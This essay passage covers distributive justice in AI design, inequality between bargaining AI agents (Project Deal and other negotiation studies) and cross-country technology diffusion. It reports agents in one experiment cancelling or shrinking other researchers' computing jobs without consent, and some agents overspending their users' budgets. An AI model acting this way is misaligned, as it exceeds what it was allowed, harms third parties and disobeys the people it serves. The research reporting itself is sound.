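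The chance might be that good in a district with a working tax office and an elected government. It is probably lower if the users live in California and the non-users in Burkina Faso. The American government could tax the users and send the money abroad as aid, but it doesn't answer to the non-users and could stop at any time.

Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that redistribution is important but not enough even where it happens, because designers lose opportunities to prevent inequality once a system is in use, and money can't fully repair damage to people's self-respect. He quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who points out that a credit scoring system can help cause the defaults it predicts, because borrowers it labels risky pay more for loans, which makes them more likely to default. A later payment might cover the farmer's extra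 interest, but it wouldn't give her back the seasons in which she couldn't afford to plant, or her standing with other lenders.

But fair design can also require a large sacrifice. In the second version of the example, choosing Y means giving up 160 points, which could help a poor district a lot if they could be transferred reliably.

### What each person is owed

Utilitarians believe that everyone is owed equal consideration and that the best policy is the one with the highest total welfare. They reject the original X but accept the richer version, even if nobody makes the transfer. Neuman (2026) explains in *Justice After Identity* that the economist John Harsanyi reached a utilitarian conclusion from behind a veil of ignorance. If you had an equal chance of being any of the 100 people and wanted to maximize your expected welfare, you would choose the richer X, which averages 3.6 points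 per person, over Y, which averages 2.

Rawls imagined a similar choice and reached a different answer. For him, some people's gains can't simply make up for severe losses to others. His difference principle allows inequalities in goods such as income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Some people would now add access to AI agents to these goods. Gabriel applies the principle to AI that helps determine who gets loans, jobs or public services. A system fails if it makes the worst-off person worse off, and it can also fail if another design would help that person more.

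A Rawlsian would therefore reject the richer X without a transfer, and wouldn't be satisfied with a transfer of 4 or 6. If taxes wasted nothing and discouraged nobody, the government should keep transferring points until everyone had 3.6. In practice it would stop earlier, because high taxes would shrink the total. The principle may not help the farmer, because Rawls developed it for the institutions of a single society. It covers her only if one extends it to the world, as Gabriel's strongest version does.

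Under the capability approach, which began with Sen, the points matter for what they allow people to do. According to *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), the approach assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be, and by whether they can make choices that matter to them. Of two non-users with one point each, one might have a cheaper phone plan that she can't use because she can't read, while the other can now borrow money to buy seed. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum holds that some freedoms are so central that a life without them falls short of human dignity, which suggests that no amount of benefit to users could justify taking them away. The capability approach is close to how most people would describe the farmer's problem, but it is difficult to turn into a training goal because somebody has to decide which abilities matter and measure them among people who never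 use the system.

A fourth answer comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which treats freedom as the absence of domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies it to AI, using an image from the philosopher Philip Pettit in which you are free only if the doors in front of you are open and no doorkeeper can close them whenever he likes. On this view, non-users who receive their 4 points every year are still unfree if the users can stop the transfers at will. It holds that non-users are owed power of their own over the people who affect their lives, such as an enforceable legal claim.

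This gives non-users a complaint even under Policy Y. They are a point better off because the developer chose Y, and the developer could switch to X next year without asking them. The complaint is serious, but almost nobody could have direct power over every system that affects them. The lawyer in Paris has no direct power over her bank's model and depends on courts and regulators to hold the bank to account. The farmer may have no court or regulator that can hold the developer to account.

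### Every goal weighs people somehow

Any goal affecting more than one person has to weigh them against each other. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a theorem of Harsanyi's. If a society's preferences meet standard conditions of rational choice, and society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then those preferences must amount to a weighted sum of individual welfare. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so the choice of weights can still be hidden or suspicious. Developers who avoid choosing them end up with some anyway, because a common training method pools people's ratings of a model's answers, which can give minorities less influence.

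Wojtowicz and colleagues show how a developer could choose openly. They represent each person's preferences as a list of numbers, one for each feature of an outcome that the person might care about. They then calculate a model's impact, which is a list of how much of each feature the model's choices deliver overall. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives that person's welfare. The developer can then search for the impact with the highest weighted total welfare, subject to limits such as a maximum harm to any person or group. The method assumes that preferences add up in this way. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried it on data about people's preferences in kidney allocation, food donation, chatbot answers and trolley problems. To use it for the lender's model, somebody would first have to find out what the farmer wants.

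The charge of hiding something is fairer when aimed at companies' public statements. No one can tell from a promise to benefit all of humanity whether a non-user counts as much as a user, a fifth as much or not at all. The developer may not know either. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to distribute tasks, treated as work opportunities, among 12 smaller AI models of varying ability that stood in for people. On a scale where 1 means perfectly equal shares, the 20 models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, while random allocation scored 0.82.

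Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models favored the group's output over equality, but some of the inequality probably came from allocating tasks badly. A simple rule that gave tasks to the best performers scored 122 for output per unit of cost, and no model scored above 70. Putting threats or temptations in the instructions also moved the models towards more equal shares, so it is hard to describe their allocations as a considered policy about whose interests count.

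If developers published the weights, non-users and their governments would know what to object to. Publication wouldn't make the weights fair, because a developer could announce that non-users count for 0.2 and keep harming them.

### Minimum protections for everyone

A more promising way around the problem is to guarantee everyone a few basic protections and otherwise let users do as they like. *Claude's Constitution* is structured somewhat like this. It generally puts avoiding harm to outsiders above helping customers. Korinek and Balwit say societies commonly use rights to express what they agree on while leaving other questions open. In the original example, a rule that nobody may end up below zero excludes Policy X, so even a developer that cares only about its users has to choose Y, and nobody needs to agree on weights.

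Another policy, Z, gives each user 9 points and each non-user nothing. It satisfies the rule, and a developer that counts only users prefers it to Y, because users get 180 points in total under Z and 120 under Y. Y is better for the non-users and for the district as a whole, which gets 200 points under Y and 180 under Z. The rule protects non-users from loss but doesn't entitle them to a share of the gains.

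The rule also needs a baseline for measuring harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare each person's welfare with what choosing at random would give them. A coin flip between X and Y would give users 8 points on average and non-users −1. Against that baseline, X harms the non-users by 2 points and Y harms the users by 2, so a strict ban on harm would rule out both policies. If the baseline is how people lived before the system arrived, only X harms anyone. The second baseline seems more natural here, but choosing it is also a decision about how to distribute benefits and harms.

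People also disagree about how high the minimum should be. Gabriel notes that rights against harm have wide support but rule out only certain actions. Rights to things like food, health care and education would give developers more guidance but have much less support in practice. The protections that are easiest to agree on are therefore likely to be the least demanding.

Even a low minimum would help someone with no other protection, and it could rise. Gabriel cites the philosopher Henry Shue's idea that human rights guard against "standard threats", which change over time, so AI might justify new rights. A right against unfair discrimination would already give the farmer a complaint against the lender, if she could find out how its model scored her. But it would do little about the grain trader, because no widely accepted right guarantees her a price for her sorghum. A model that accurately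 predicts the least she will accept can help him pay her exactly that without lying to her or breaking any law.

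## The view that unequal AI agents shift power, and the experiments that test it

The farmer could do better against the grain trader's model if she had an AI agent of her own. It could check prices in the next district, ask other traders for offers and tell the grain trader that she is willing to wait a week. But if the grain trader's agent bargains better than hers, or he runs fifty agents and she has one, he may still get the better deal.

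People who hold this view worry less about the goal a developer gives an AI system than about who has such a system working for them. Sharp and colleagues, who make the case in detail, present agentic inequality as a risk rather than a forecast. They think agents could narrow existing gaps if enough people had good ones.

### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp and colleagues treat availability as the most basic inequality, because someone with no usable agent has to bargain, apply and complain by hand.

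An agent's quality depends on its speed, reliability, temperament and access to outside systems, as well as the intelligence of its underlying model. An agent that reasons well about grain prices but can't see current offers or send a payment can only give advice. Access could stay unequal even if intelligence gets cheaper, because banks, cloud companies and software platforms may still decide whose agents can connect to their systems. Governments could add to the inequality by letting companies export only weakened versions of their best agents.

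*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports that in a simulated market, every model tested tended to take the first proposal it received, which gave fast responses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over good ones. A seller who paid for faster computing could therefore win sales with a worse product, which would hurt buyers as well as slower sellers.

Someone with many agents can try several approaches to a problem at once. A group of mediocre agents sometimes beats a single better one, especially if they use different models, tools or instructions. Copies of the same agent soon start to duplicate each other's work, which limits the benefit of buying more of them. But repetition is good enough for some purposes. Sharp and colleagues worry about well-funded groups overwhelming public consultations, and a thousand comments can bury a farmer's even if they all make the same point.

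### Whether agents differ from earlier tools

The trader has probably always had better tools than the farmer. Sharp and colleagues give two reasons to think agents differ from earlier tools. First, agents can work while their owner sleeps, whereas a tool only helps people do more in the hours they work, so running many agents is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool. Second, agents compete directly with each other, negotiating, bidding and planning on their owners' behalf faster than any person could follow.

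Rich people have long hired lawyers and brokers who work while their clients sleep and who argue with other people's lawyers, so these advantages of AI agents are not entirely new. Sharp and colleagues recognize that societies already tolerate large inequalities in access to such help, and they leave open whether access to AI agents should meet a stricter standard.

The bigger change may be that adding one more delegate costs less. A company with ten thousand small disputes can't afford a good lawyer for each, so it drops many of them. With cheap agents, it could fight them all, but a customer could also contest a $30 charge that no lawyer would bother with. Cheap delegation favors the company only if its agents are better or more numerous, or if the customer has none.

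Several studies have found that AI tools help inexperienced workers most, but Sharp and colleagues doubt that the same will be true of agents. The workers in those studies used AI to help them do their jobs, whereas a company might use agents to run a whole process with few people involved.

### When every agent serves its owner

Suppose the trader can resell a sack of sorghum for $30 and the farmer won't sell it for less than $20. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they have $10 to divide. Two equally good agents might settle at $25. But if the trader's agent works out from the farmer's past sales that she needs cash by Friday, it might hold out for $21.

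The farmer's agent got her the best price it could. Training both agents to follow their owners' wishes more faithfully wouldn't get her the other $4. Someone who puts alignment first could call this an ordinary market problem that taxes or competition law should deal with. That may be right, but then making every agent obey its owner doesn't settle how much power each owner has.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat the design of agents as a game in which each agent aims to get the most for its own client. They show that the equilibrium can be bad for the group, and sometimes all the owners lose. They want mediators to change the incentives.

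In Paliskara and Namchittai's experiments, teams of agents did worse for the group than a single shared agent. They also recorded how the agents treated each other's users. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all the work. Agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without their consent about 4 to 7 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did.

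Runs that included this interference usually produced more value overall, though a researcher who arrived in the morning to find her job gone would still be unpleasantly surprised. Each team used a single model, so the results don't show whether the pushier agents would take resources from the gentler ones if they met.

### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude buy and sell belongings on their behalf for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Anthropic used the answers to write instructions for each person's agent and gave everyone $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees.

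Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know about the difference. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and employees brought in and exchanged their things after its agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

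In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. Each difference was more than a fifth of the median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

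The result for the number of deals is fairly solid, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and compared each person with themselves. The price differences are less certain, because the agents chose whom to trade with. Anthropic warns that it may have overstated the effect on prices if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. But missing the best customers would also be a disadvantage for the people with Haiku.

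Afterwards, Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Participants also saw their results from all four markets and ranked them. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

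Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The evidence fits this, but 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. Some of them may also have cared more about what they ended up with than about a few dollars. One man's Opus agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. On the other hand, participants could compare the results of four markets, which ordinary customers can't do. Someone who pays $24 through an agent won't normally find out that a better agent would have paid $19.

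The setting was also unusual in that the participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and they traded with colleagues for small sums. At least one told Claude that it was important to come across as nice. No business with thousands of customers and records of their past behavior took part. All the agents came from one developer, and every participant had an agent, so the experiment can't show whether the people with Haiku did worse than they would have done by haggling themselves. When Anthropic asked participants whether they would pay for such a service, 46 percent said yes.

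### Who gets the better price

The closest precedent for Project Deal used simulated customers. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain with each other over electronics, vehicles and real estate. The list prices were real, but an AI model estimated what each item had cost the seller. To measure the harm from a weak agent, they compared 39 completed deals for each pairing they examined. Buyers with a weak agent paid 1 to 2 percent more than in negotiations between two strong agents, and sellers with a weak agent took in 7 to 14 percent less.

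The average price was about $1.4 million, so expensive property must account for most of the money, and the percentages may be a poor guide to what people would lose when buying a phone. Most shops charge every customer the same price, so for now a shopper with a weak agent loses little. The gap would matter more if agents made haggling common again, and it already matters to people who negotiate their rent, their wages or the price of their crops.

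The choice of agent made more difference to sellers than to buyers. Against the weakest model, the discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling, but by only 2.6 points depending on which was buying. It's hard to say what this means for the farmer. She is a seller, but the seller's agent in the experiment had better information than the buyer's because it had both the cost and the list price, whereas her trader has better information than she does.

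Weak agents didn't always follow their users' instructions either. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went over its budget as a buyer in about 12 percent of cases. Across the models, this happened more often when the budget was low, so poorer users would be most at risk of overspending. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its user wanted to spend $500. Richer users could lose money in a different way, because buyers' agents with a generous budget tended to accept the first price they could afford. Some even paid more than the list price after telling the seller their budget.

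The iPhone deal was a failure of direct alignment, because the agent didn't do what its user wanted. People who put alignment first can fairly say that better engineering will fix this kind of harm, and results from newer models support that claim. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models. The least capable group agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, despite instructions not to, while the most capable models never did. Nearly all the money-losing contracts involved two older models that don't reason step by step before they answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was in the same group but does reason, had a rate of 2.9 percent. Cheap agents will probably stop making most of these mistakes.

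People with weaker AI agents could get worse terms. In Liang and Xu's game, a buyer and a seller must agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knows how strong demand is. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, the seller made an average profit of $931. When GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, the seller made an average of $680. GPT-5.2 did better partly by holding out longer.

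But a stronger model doesn't always win against one from another company. Alibaba's highly capable Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent of the gains when selling to the best models from OpenAI and Google, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 percent in the same position. Liang and Xu can't say which part of the companies' training caused this difference. Customers therefore can't reliably judge how well an agent will bargain from its price or its scores on general tests.

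The division of the gains depended more on each side's patience than on the model's capability. Liang and Xu set patience by giving both agents figures for how quickly a deal lost value to each side with delay. Buyers got 40 percent of the gains when the seller was much more patient and 71 percent when the buyer was. Liang and Xu could explain only about 15 percent of the variation in how the gains were divided, and patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained part.

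Richer people tend to be able to wait longer for a deal. The trader can wait until next month, while the farmer may have school fees to pay. She could tell her agent to bargain as if she were in no hurry, and Liang and Xu point out that this instruction costs nothing to give. But if the trader's agent waits too, she goes without the cash. By the economic theory that Liang and Xu use as a benchmark, buyers should have received about 13 and 91 percent of the gains in those two situations. The agents' actual deals were much closer to an even split, so the impatient side did better than the theory predicts, which should reassure the farmer a little.

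### The person giving the instructions

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write their own instructions for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and for another selling it. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and they all had the same goal because they earned a larger bonus if their agents got better prices.

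Their results still varied widely. The content of the instructions explained 63 percent of the variation, while people's measured characteristics explained about 17 percent. Using a better model didn't make much difference. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk by Imas, reports that people who negotiated in person mostly split the difference, and that a gap between men and women reversed when agents did the bargaining. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to do what you want "machine fluency" and see it as a possible new source of inequality.

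In Project Deal, the model mattered a lot, and telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Anthropic acknowledges the tension between the two results. One possible explanation is that the employees didn't write their own instructions. Claude asked everyone similar questions and Anthropic turned the answers into prompts, which may have removed most of the advantage of being good at writing instructions. Anthropic also tested only whether instructions were aggressive, and instructions can be good or bad in many other ways.

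*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) also suggests that an agent's negotiating style affects its results. It describes a competition in which entrants wrote prompts for AI agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share.

If the explanation about the interview is right, a good interview could help the farmer more than a more expensive model would. Researchers could test this by repeating the car experiment and giving half the participants an interview instead of a blank page. The farmer would still need an interview in Mooré, with an agent that had some knowledge of sorghum.

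### When a weak agent is better than none

A person with a weak agent may be at a disadvantage against someone with a strong one but still much better off than with no help. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants that now goes mostly to wealthy people. The farmer has none of these, so even a mediocre agent might be the first adviser she has ever had.

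She would care about effort as well as price. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that people choosing an agent weigh the quality of its decisions against the effort it saves. An agent that gets a slightly lower price for her grain but saves her a day's walk to market might still be worth using.

Some experimental evidence suggests that agents can help people who aren't using them. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play trading games in groups of three. Players traded colored chips that each of them valued differently, so a trade could benefit both sides. In one game they had access to an AI adviser, in another to a coach that commented on their planned moves, and in a third to a delegate that could make the move for them. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

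In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved about 54 percent of the highest possible gains, and groups with access to the delegate achieved about 8 percentage points more. This difference is only suggestive, because it was no longer statistically significant after Zhu, Thain and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The adviser and the coach made little difference, because people often ignored or changed what the AI suggested. The adviser was still the most popular. When asked which they would use again, 44 percent of people chose it and 19 percent chose the delegate.

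The trades that people proposed themselves also created more value when delegates were available. On average, each was worth 3.11 points to the two sides combined, compared with 2.68 in games with the adviser and 2.75 with the coach. Zhu, Thain and colleagues estimate that the delegates raised the gains of players who weren't using AI by 21.6 percent. The delegates seem to have found trades that helped both sides, whereas people tended to stick to cautious swaps such as one chip for one chip.

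It's unclear how far this would help the farmer. Players who didn't use AI on a turn had chosen not to, and everyone had access to the same agent, so nobody faced an opponent with a stronger one. The game also offered many trades that benefited both sides, whereas a higher price for a used car helps the seller at the buyer's expense. Project Deal was probably somewhere in between. Its agents could haggle over the price of a broken bike, but many of the things they sold might otherwise have gone unused, so even someone whose Haiku agent got a bad price may have gained.

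### Agents and platforms

Many of people's most unequal relationships online are with platforms rather than with other people. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could weaken platforms' power over their users. An agent could compare prices across sites, cancel subscriptions, contest unfair charges and move its user to a competitor without her having to learn a new system. Agents could also find other customers with the same complaint and organize them to leave together.

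Pattison and colleagues accept that people with better agents might dominate people with worse ones, and don't expect an easy solution. But they question whether this would be worse than existing inequalities. A shopper whose agent is half as good as a retailer's might still be in a stronger position than a shopper with no agent who has to click through the retailer's own pages.

The argument depends on platforms letting the agents in. Amazon has sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agents shop on Amazon for users, and several other large platforms restrict automated access in their terms of service. They have some reason to, since platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. But a platform could also use the extra traffic as an excuse to shut out rival agents and steer customers towards its own agent,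 while profiting from what they buy.

Pattison and colleagues want a strong presumption that people may send an agent anywhere they are entitled to go themselves, with restrictions only where a platform can point to a concrete risk. Without a rule like this, agents might do little to reduce the power of platforms, however capable the models become. Access to a capable model also wouldn't be enough to fulfil universal basic agency, the proposal that everyone is owed access to AI agents of sufficient quality.

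### Relative loss and absolute gain

People who disagree about unequal agents often make different comparisons. The table below again uses the sack of sorghum and invented numbers to show how much the farmer might earn above her minimum price of $20.

| Farmer's agent | Trader has no agent | Trader has a strong agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | $5 | $2 |
| Weak | $6 | $3 |
| Strong | $7 | $5 |

The farmer is right to use a weak agent rather than none, because it earns her $1 more whatever the trader has. But if the trader has a strong agent, she earns $2 less with the weak agent than she would with a strong one. The arrival of agents has also made her poorer, since she earns $3 when both of them use agents and earned $5 when neither did.

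The table is based on the assumption that agents only divide a fixed sum. If the farmer's weak agent found a buyer in the city who would pay $35, she might earn $6 or $7 even against a strong agent. She would still earn less than people with better agents, but more than she did before.

An experiment that only compared farmers given an agent with farmers who had none would show the $1 benefit, but not the $3 that farmers lose when the trader gets an agent and they don't. Project Deal compared strong agents with weak ones but had no participants without an agent. Zhu, Thain and colleagues included people working unaided but never gave players agents of different quality.

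A better experiment would randomly give each side no agent, a weak one or a strong one, which makes nine combinations. It would use goods people want to trade, and some traders would be businesses with records of their customers' past behavior. The researchers would measure the time people spent and count failed deals, since average prices leave out anyone who couldn't find a buyer. They would also need to vary how many agents each person had. Project Deal and the negotiation studies gave each person only one, so they leave delegating to many agents almost untested.

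The most informative experiment would compare people whose weak agents face strong ones with pairs of people who have no agents. If the people with weak agents earned more, the inequality would lie in how the gains were shared, and the case for spreading cheap agents quickly would be strong. If they earned less, cheap agents would only limit the damage, and people would need agents about as good as those they faced. The experiment should also include people without agents whose counterparts have them, because they may lose the most and improving weak agents wouldn't help them.

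A single round of trading would show who gets more money, but not whether power shifts. To test that, researchers would have to run the market for months and let people spend their earnings on better agents. Small differences in price could become lasting differences in bargaining power if early winners kept extending their lead, but the advantage might be temporary if the cheap agents caught up.

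## How earlier technologies spread between countries

Earlier technologies offer a partial test of the expectation that AI will eventually spread to everyone. During the twentieth century, new inventions reached poor countries sooner and sooner, yet most of these countries fell further behind rich ones. This suggests that a technology's arrival in a country is not enough for people there to benefit.

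*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) follows 25 major technologies through 139 countries over two centuries, from a cotton-spinning machine of 1779 to the internet, which it dates to 1983. For each country, the paper estimates the adoption lag (the time between a technology's invention and its first use there) and the intensity of use (how widely and heavily people use it once it has arrived).

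### Reading a diffusion curve

Suppose you plot the number of telephone lines in a country, relative to the size of its economy, against time. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, the curve rises steeply after the first telephones arrive and then flattens. Comin had found in earlier work with Bart Hobijn that these curves have much the same shape in every country but different positions. If telephones reach one country 30 years later than another, its curve lies 30 years further to the right, and this shift gives the adoption lag. If its people end up using telephones less, its curve also lies lower, and the downward shift gives the intensity of use.

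It isn't obvious how to tell the two apart, because a country with few telephones today might have started late or might be heading for a permanently low level. Comin and Mestieri use the bend in the curve. Without the adjustments for wages and for trends that a whole group of countries shares, their equation looks like this:

log(use ÷ GDP) = level + trend × year + b × log(years since arrival)

Only the last term is curved. It grows as much between one year of use and two as it does between 50 years and 100. The faster growth in telephone lines is slowing, the more recently telephones probably arrived. The curvature gives the arrival date, and the remaining difference in height then gives the intensity. The method needs some records from the early, curved part, but they don't have to go back to the year of the first telephone.

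The equation also accounts for rich people buying more of everything, so a low intensity means that a country uses less of a technology than its income would predict. Comin and Mestieri express intensity as an index relative to the average of 17 Western countries (a group that includes Japan). The index measures how fully a country uses the technology, not how many machines it has. In their model, a 1 percent change in the index changes the output produced with a technology by about 4.6 percent, so a modest gap in the index can be very wide on the graph.

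The quickest tenth of countries had the telephone within 4 years of its invention in 1876, and the slowest tenth took 92 years or more. A rich country at the first of these marks would have had telephones from 1880, and a poor country at the second from 1968. If the two countries differed only in when they adopted the telephone, the poor country would reach the rich country's 1990 level 88 years later, in 2078. But countries also differ in how intensively they use a technology. In the top tenth, intensity is at least 90 percent of the Western average, and in the bottom tenth it is 12 percent or less. If the two countries also sit at those marks, the poor country will still be below the rich country's 1990 level in 2078.

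The mobile phone dates from 1973, and countries at the same marks got their first phones in 1984 and 1992. The delay between them has shrunk from 88 years to 8. But their intensities are 105 and 16 percent, so the rich country's is still more than six times the poor one's, compared with nearly eight times for landlines.

### Earlier arrival and weaker use

Those two countries are extreme cases. The averages for some of the technologies in the study look like this:

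| Technology | Invented | Average years to arrive | Average intensity (West = 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 | 30 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

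These averages include the Western countries, so they understate how far behind the others are. Comin and Mestieri also fit separate trends for the two groups. Those trends imply that a technology invented in 1820 reached non-Western countries about 42 years later than Western ones, and one invented in 1983 about 3 years later. Over the same period, intensity of use outside the West fell from 55 percent of the Western level to about 24 percent.

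Intensity fell very unevenly. The gaps for cars and tractors are wider than the gaps for computers and the internet, and the trend explains only 11 percent of the variation among non-Western countries. Comin and Mestieri found that a gradual decline fits the data better than a single sudden drop. It wouldn't be safe to assume from this evidence that the gap for AI will be wider than the gap for the internet.

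The figures for recent technologies also depend on short records. Comin and Hobijn released the underlying data in 2009, so the internet's long-run intensity is a projection from its early decades. Comin and Mestieri discarded about a third of their estimates, often because a country's records began too late to show the bend.

According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the steam engine took about 80 years to go from first use in high-income countries to wide adoption in lower-income ones, electricity about 40 and the internet about 20. The internet figure is higher than the 6 years in the table because Comin and Mestieri stop counting roughly when a technology first arrives in a country, for example when a university in the capital goes online. AI is spreading faster than any of these technologies, but the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025)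 finds that developing countries use it much less intensively than advanced economies do.

### From technology to income

In 1820, average income in the Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere. By 2000, it was 7.2 times. Comin and Mestieri built a model of economic growth to work out how far technology could explain the widening gap. In the model, technology starts improving faster in 1765, the year of James Watt's steam engine. After that date, the two groups of countries differ only in how long they take to adopt new inventions and how intensively they use them, with both taken from the trend lines.

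Between 1820 and 2000, the income gap widens by a factor of 2.95 in the model and, by the paper's figures, widened by a factor of 3.9 in reality. The paper therefore attributes about 75 percent of the divergence to technology. The model's final gap of 7.4 is close to the real one, but partly because its starting gap of 2.5 is too high.

They then reran the model with one or both of the trends held constant. The gap grew by a factor of 2.1 when lags and intensities both stayed at their early levels, because late adopters missed decades of industrial growth. It grew by a factor of 3.5 when intensities diverged but lags stayed long. When lags shrank but intensities stayed constant, the gap in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820.

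Differences in adoption lags account for about half of the income divergence that the model produces in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity of use account for the other half. In the twentieth century, faster arrival narrowed income gaps, but the widening gap in use more than cancelled this out. People who expect technology to spread are therefore partly right, because faster arrival helped poor countries a great deal and they would have fallen even further behind without it.

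Comin and Mestieri attributed at least two thirds of the divergence to technology in a preliminary draft with the same title (2013), and 80 percent in slides from the following year (2014). Their journal article (2018) keeps the main finding that lags converged while intensity diverged.

The figures for individual technologies also changed. In the 2014 slides, the average country used spindles and steamships almost exactly as intensively as the West, and the internet at 38 percent of the Western level. In the later text, the figures are 83 percent for spindles, 75 percent for steamships and 47 percent for the internet, so the decline from the oldest technologies to the newest is smaller than in the slides.

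Countries like Burkina Faso did worse than the non-Western average. The 2014 slides show the income gap between the West and the poorest tenth of countries growing from 2.8 times to 17.6 times. The model's figure for the end of the period is 17.2 times.

### Which way the cause runs

The model can't show that using technology makes a country richer, because its equations assume that it does. Some of the causation probably runs from wealth to technology use. A country that grows rich for another reason, such as finding oil, can afford more power stations and computers, and more schools to train people to use them.

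Comin and Mestieri deal with part of this problem. Their main estimates assume that demand for a technology rises in step with income. When they instead estimated the relationship from American, British and French history, demand rose 1.6 to 2 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. After they allowed for this, intensity still diverged, but technology's share of the income divergence fell from 75 to 67 percent. That share ranges from about 64 to 84 percent when they change the assumption about whether growth comes from new technologies or from better versions of old ones.

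The correction for income works only if poor countries respond to rising incomes as those three rich ones did. Intensity also includes whatever the equation leaves unexplained, so a low score can reflect a tax on imported machines, a lobby that protects older firms, a shortage of credit or a lack of roads for trucks. Two countries could have the same low score for different reasons, so a policy that worked in one might do nothing in the other.

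Cases where use rose for some reason other than income would be better evidence. Kenya removed its 16 percent value added tax on mobile handsets in 2009. The World Bank reports that this increased handset purchases by 200 percent and internet penetration by more than 50 percent. The figures come from the consultancy Deloitte and the GSMA, the mobile phone industry's association, and phones were already spreading quickly, so the tax cut may not have caused the whole increase. Still, the case suggests that a government can raise use without waiting for incomes to rise. Researchers could test whether incomes then rise by comparing districts that got cheap phones or electricity early with similar districts that got them late.

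### Knowledge and skipped stages

Nobody has firmly established why intensity diverged. Comin and Mestieri find no sign that newer technologies require more capital than older ones. Geography has hardly changed and the quality of political institutions has become more similar across countries, so neither can easily explain a gap that grew.

Comin (2016), in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, thinks the most natural explanation is knowledge. People learn to use a technology at work and at school, but only where somebody already uses it. Firms that know an older technology can also more easily see the uses of a newer one. Countries that industrialized early therefore kept getting better at using new technologies, while the others were stuck in what Comin and Mestieri call a "vicious circle". Comin offers this as a conjecture, and the data on the 25 technologies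 don't provide a direct test of it.

If he is right, countries will rarely be able to skip a stage. The mobile phone is the best-known exception. Landlines need a wire to every house, whereas one mast can serve many villages, so people who had never had a telephone could go straight to a mobile one and, in some places, bank with it. The average country's intensity was 34 percent of the Western level for landlines and 48 percent for mobile phones, a smaller improvement than the enthusiasm about leapfrogging would suggest. Comin points out that people in rich countries found even more uses for the new phones.

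Many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone. The World Bank therefore wants some AI services to work by voice call on basic phones, which would also help people who can't read.

If poor countries mainly lack knowledge, AI might be easier for them to use well than earlier technologies were because, unlike a tractor, an AI system can teach people how to use it. The World Bank also hopes AI will provide some of the expertise of doctors and farm advisers where they are scarce. But AI depends on older technologies that are still less widely used in poor countries. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools still have no reliable electricity, and more than two thirds have no dependable internet access. The World Bank also finds that firms took up AI quickly partly because they already used other digital tools, which fits Comin's argument that older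 technologies prepare the way for newer ones.

### Waiting for medicine

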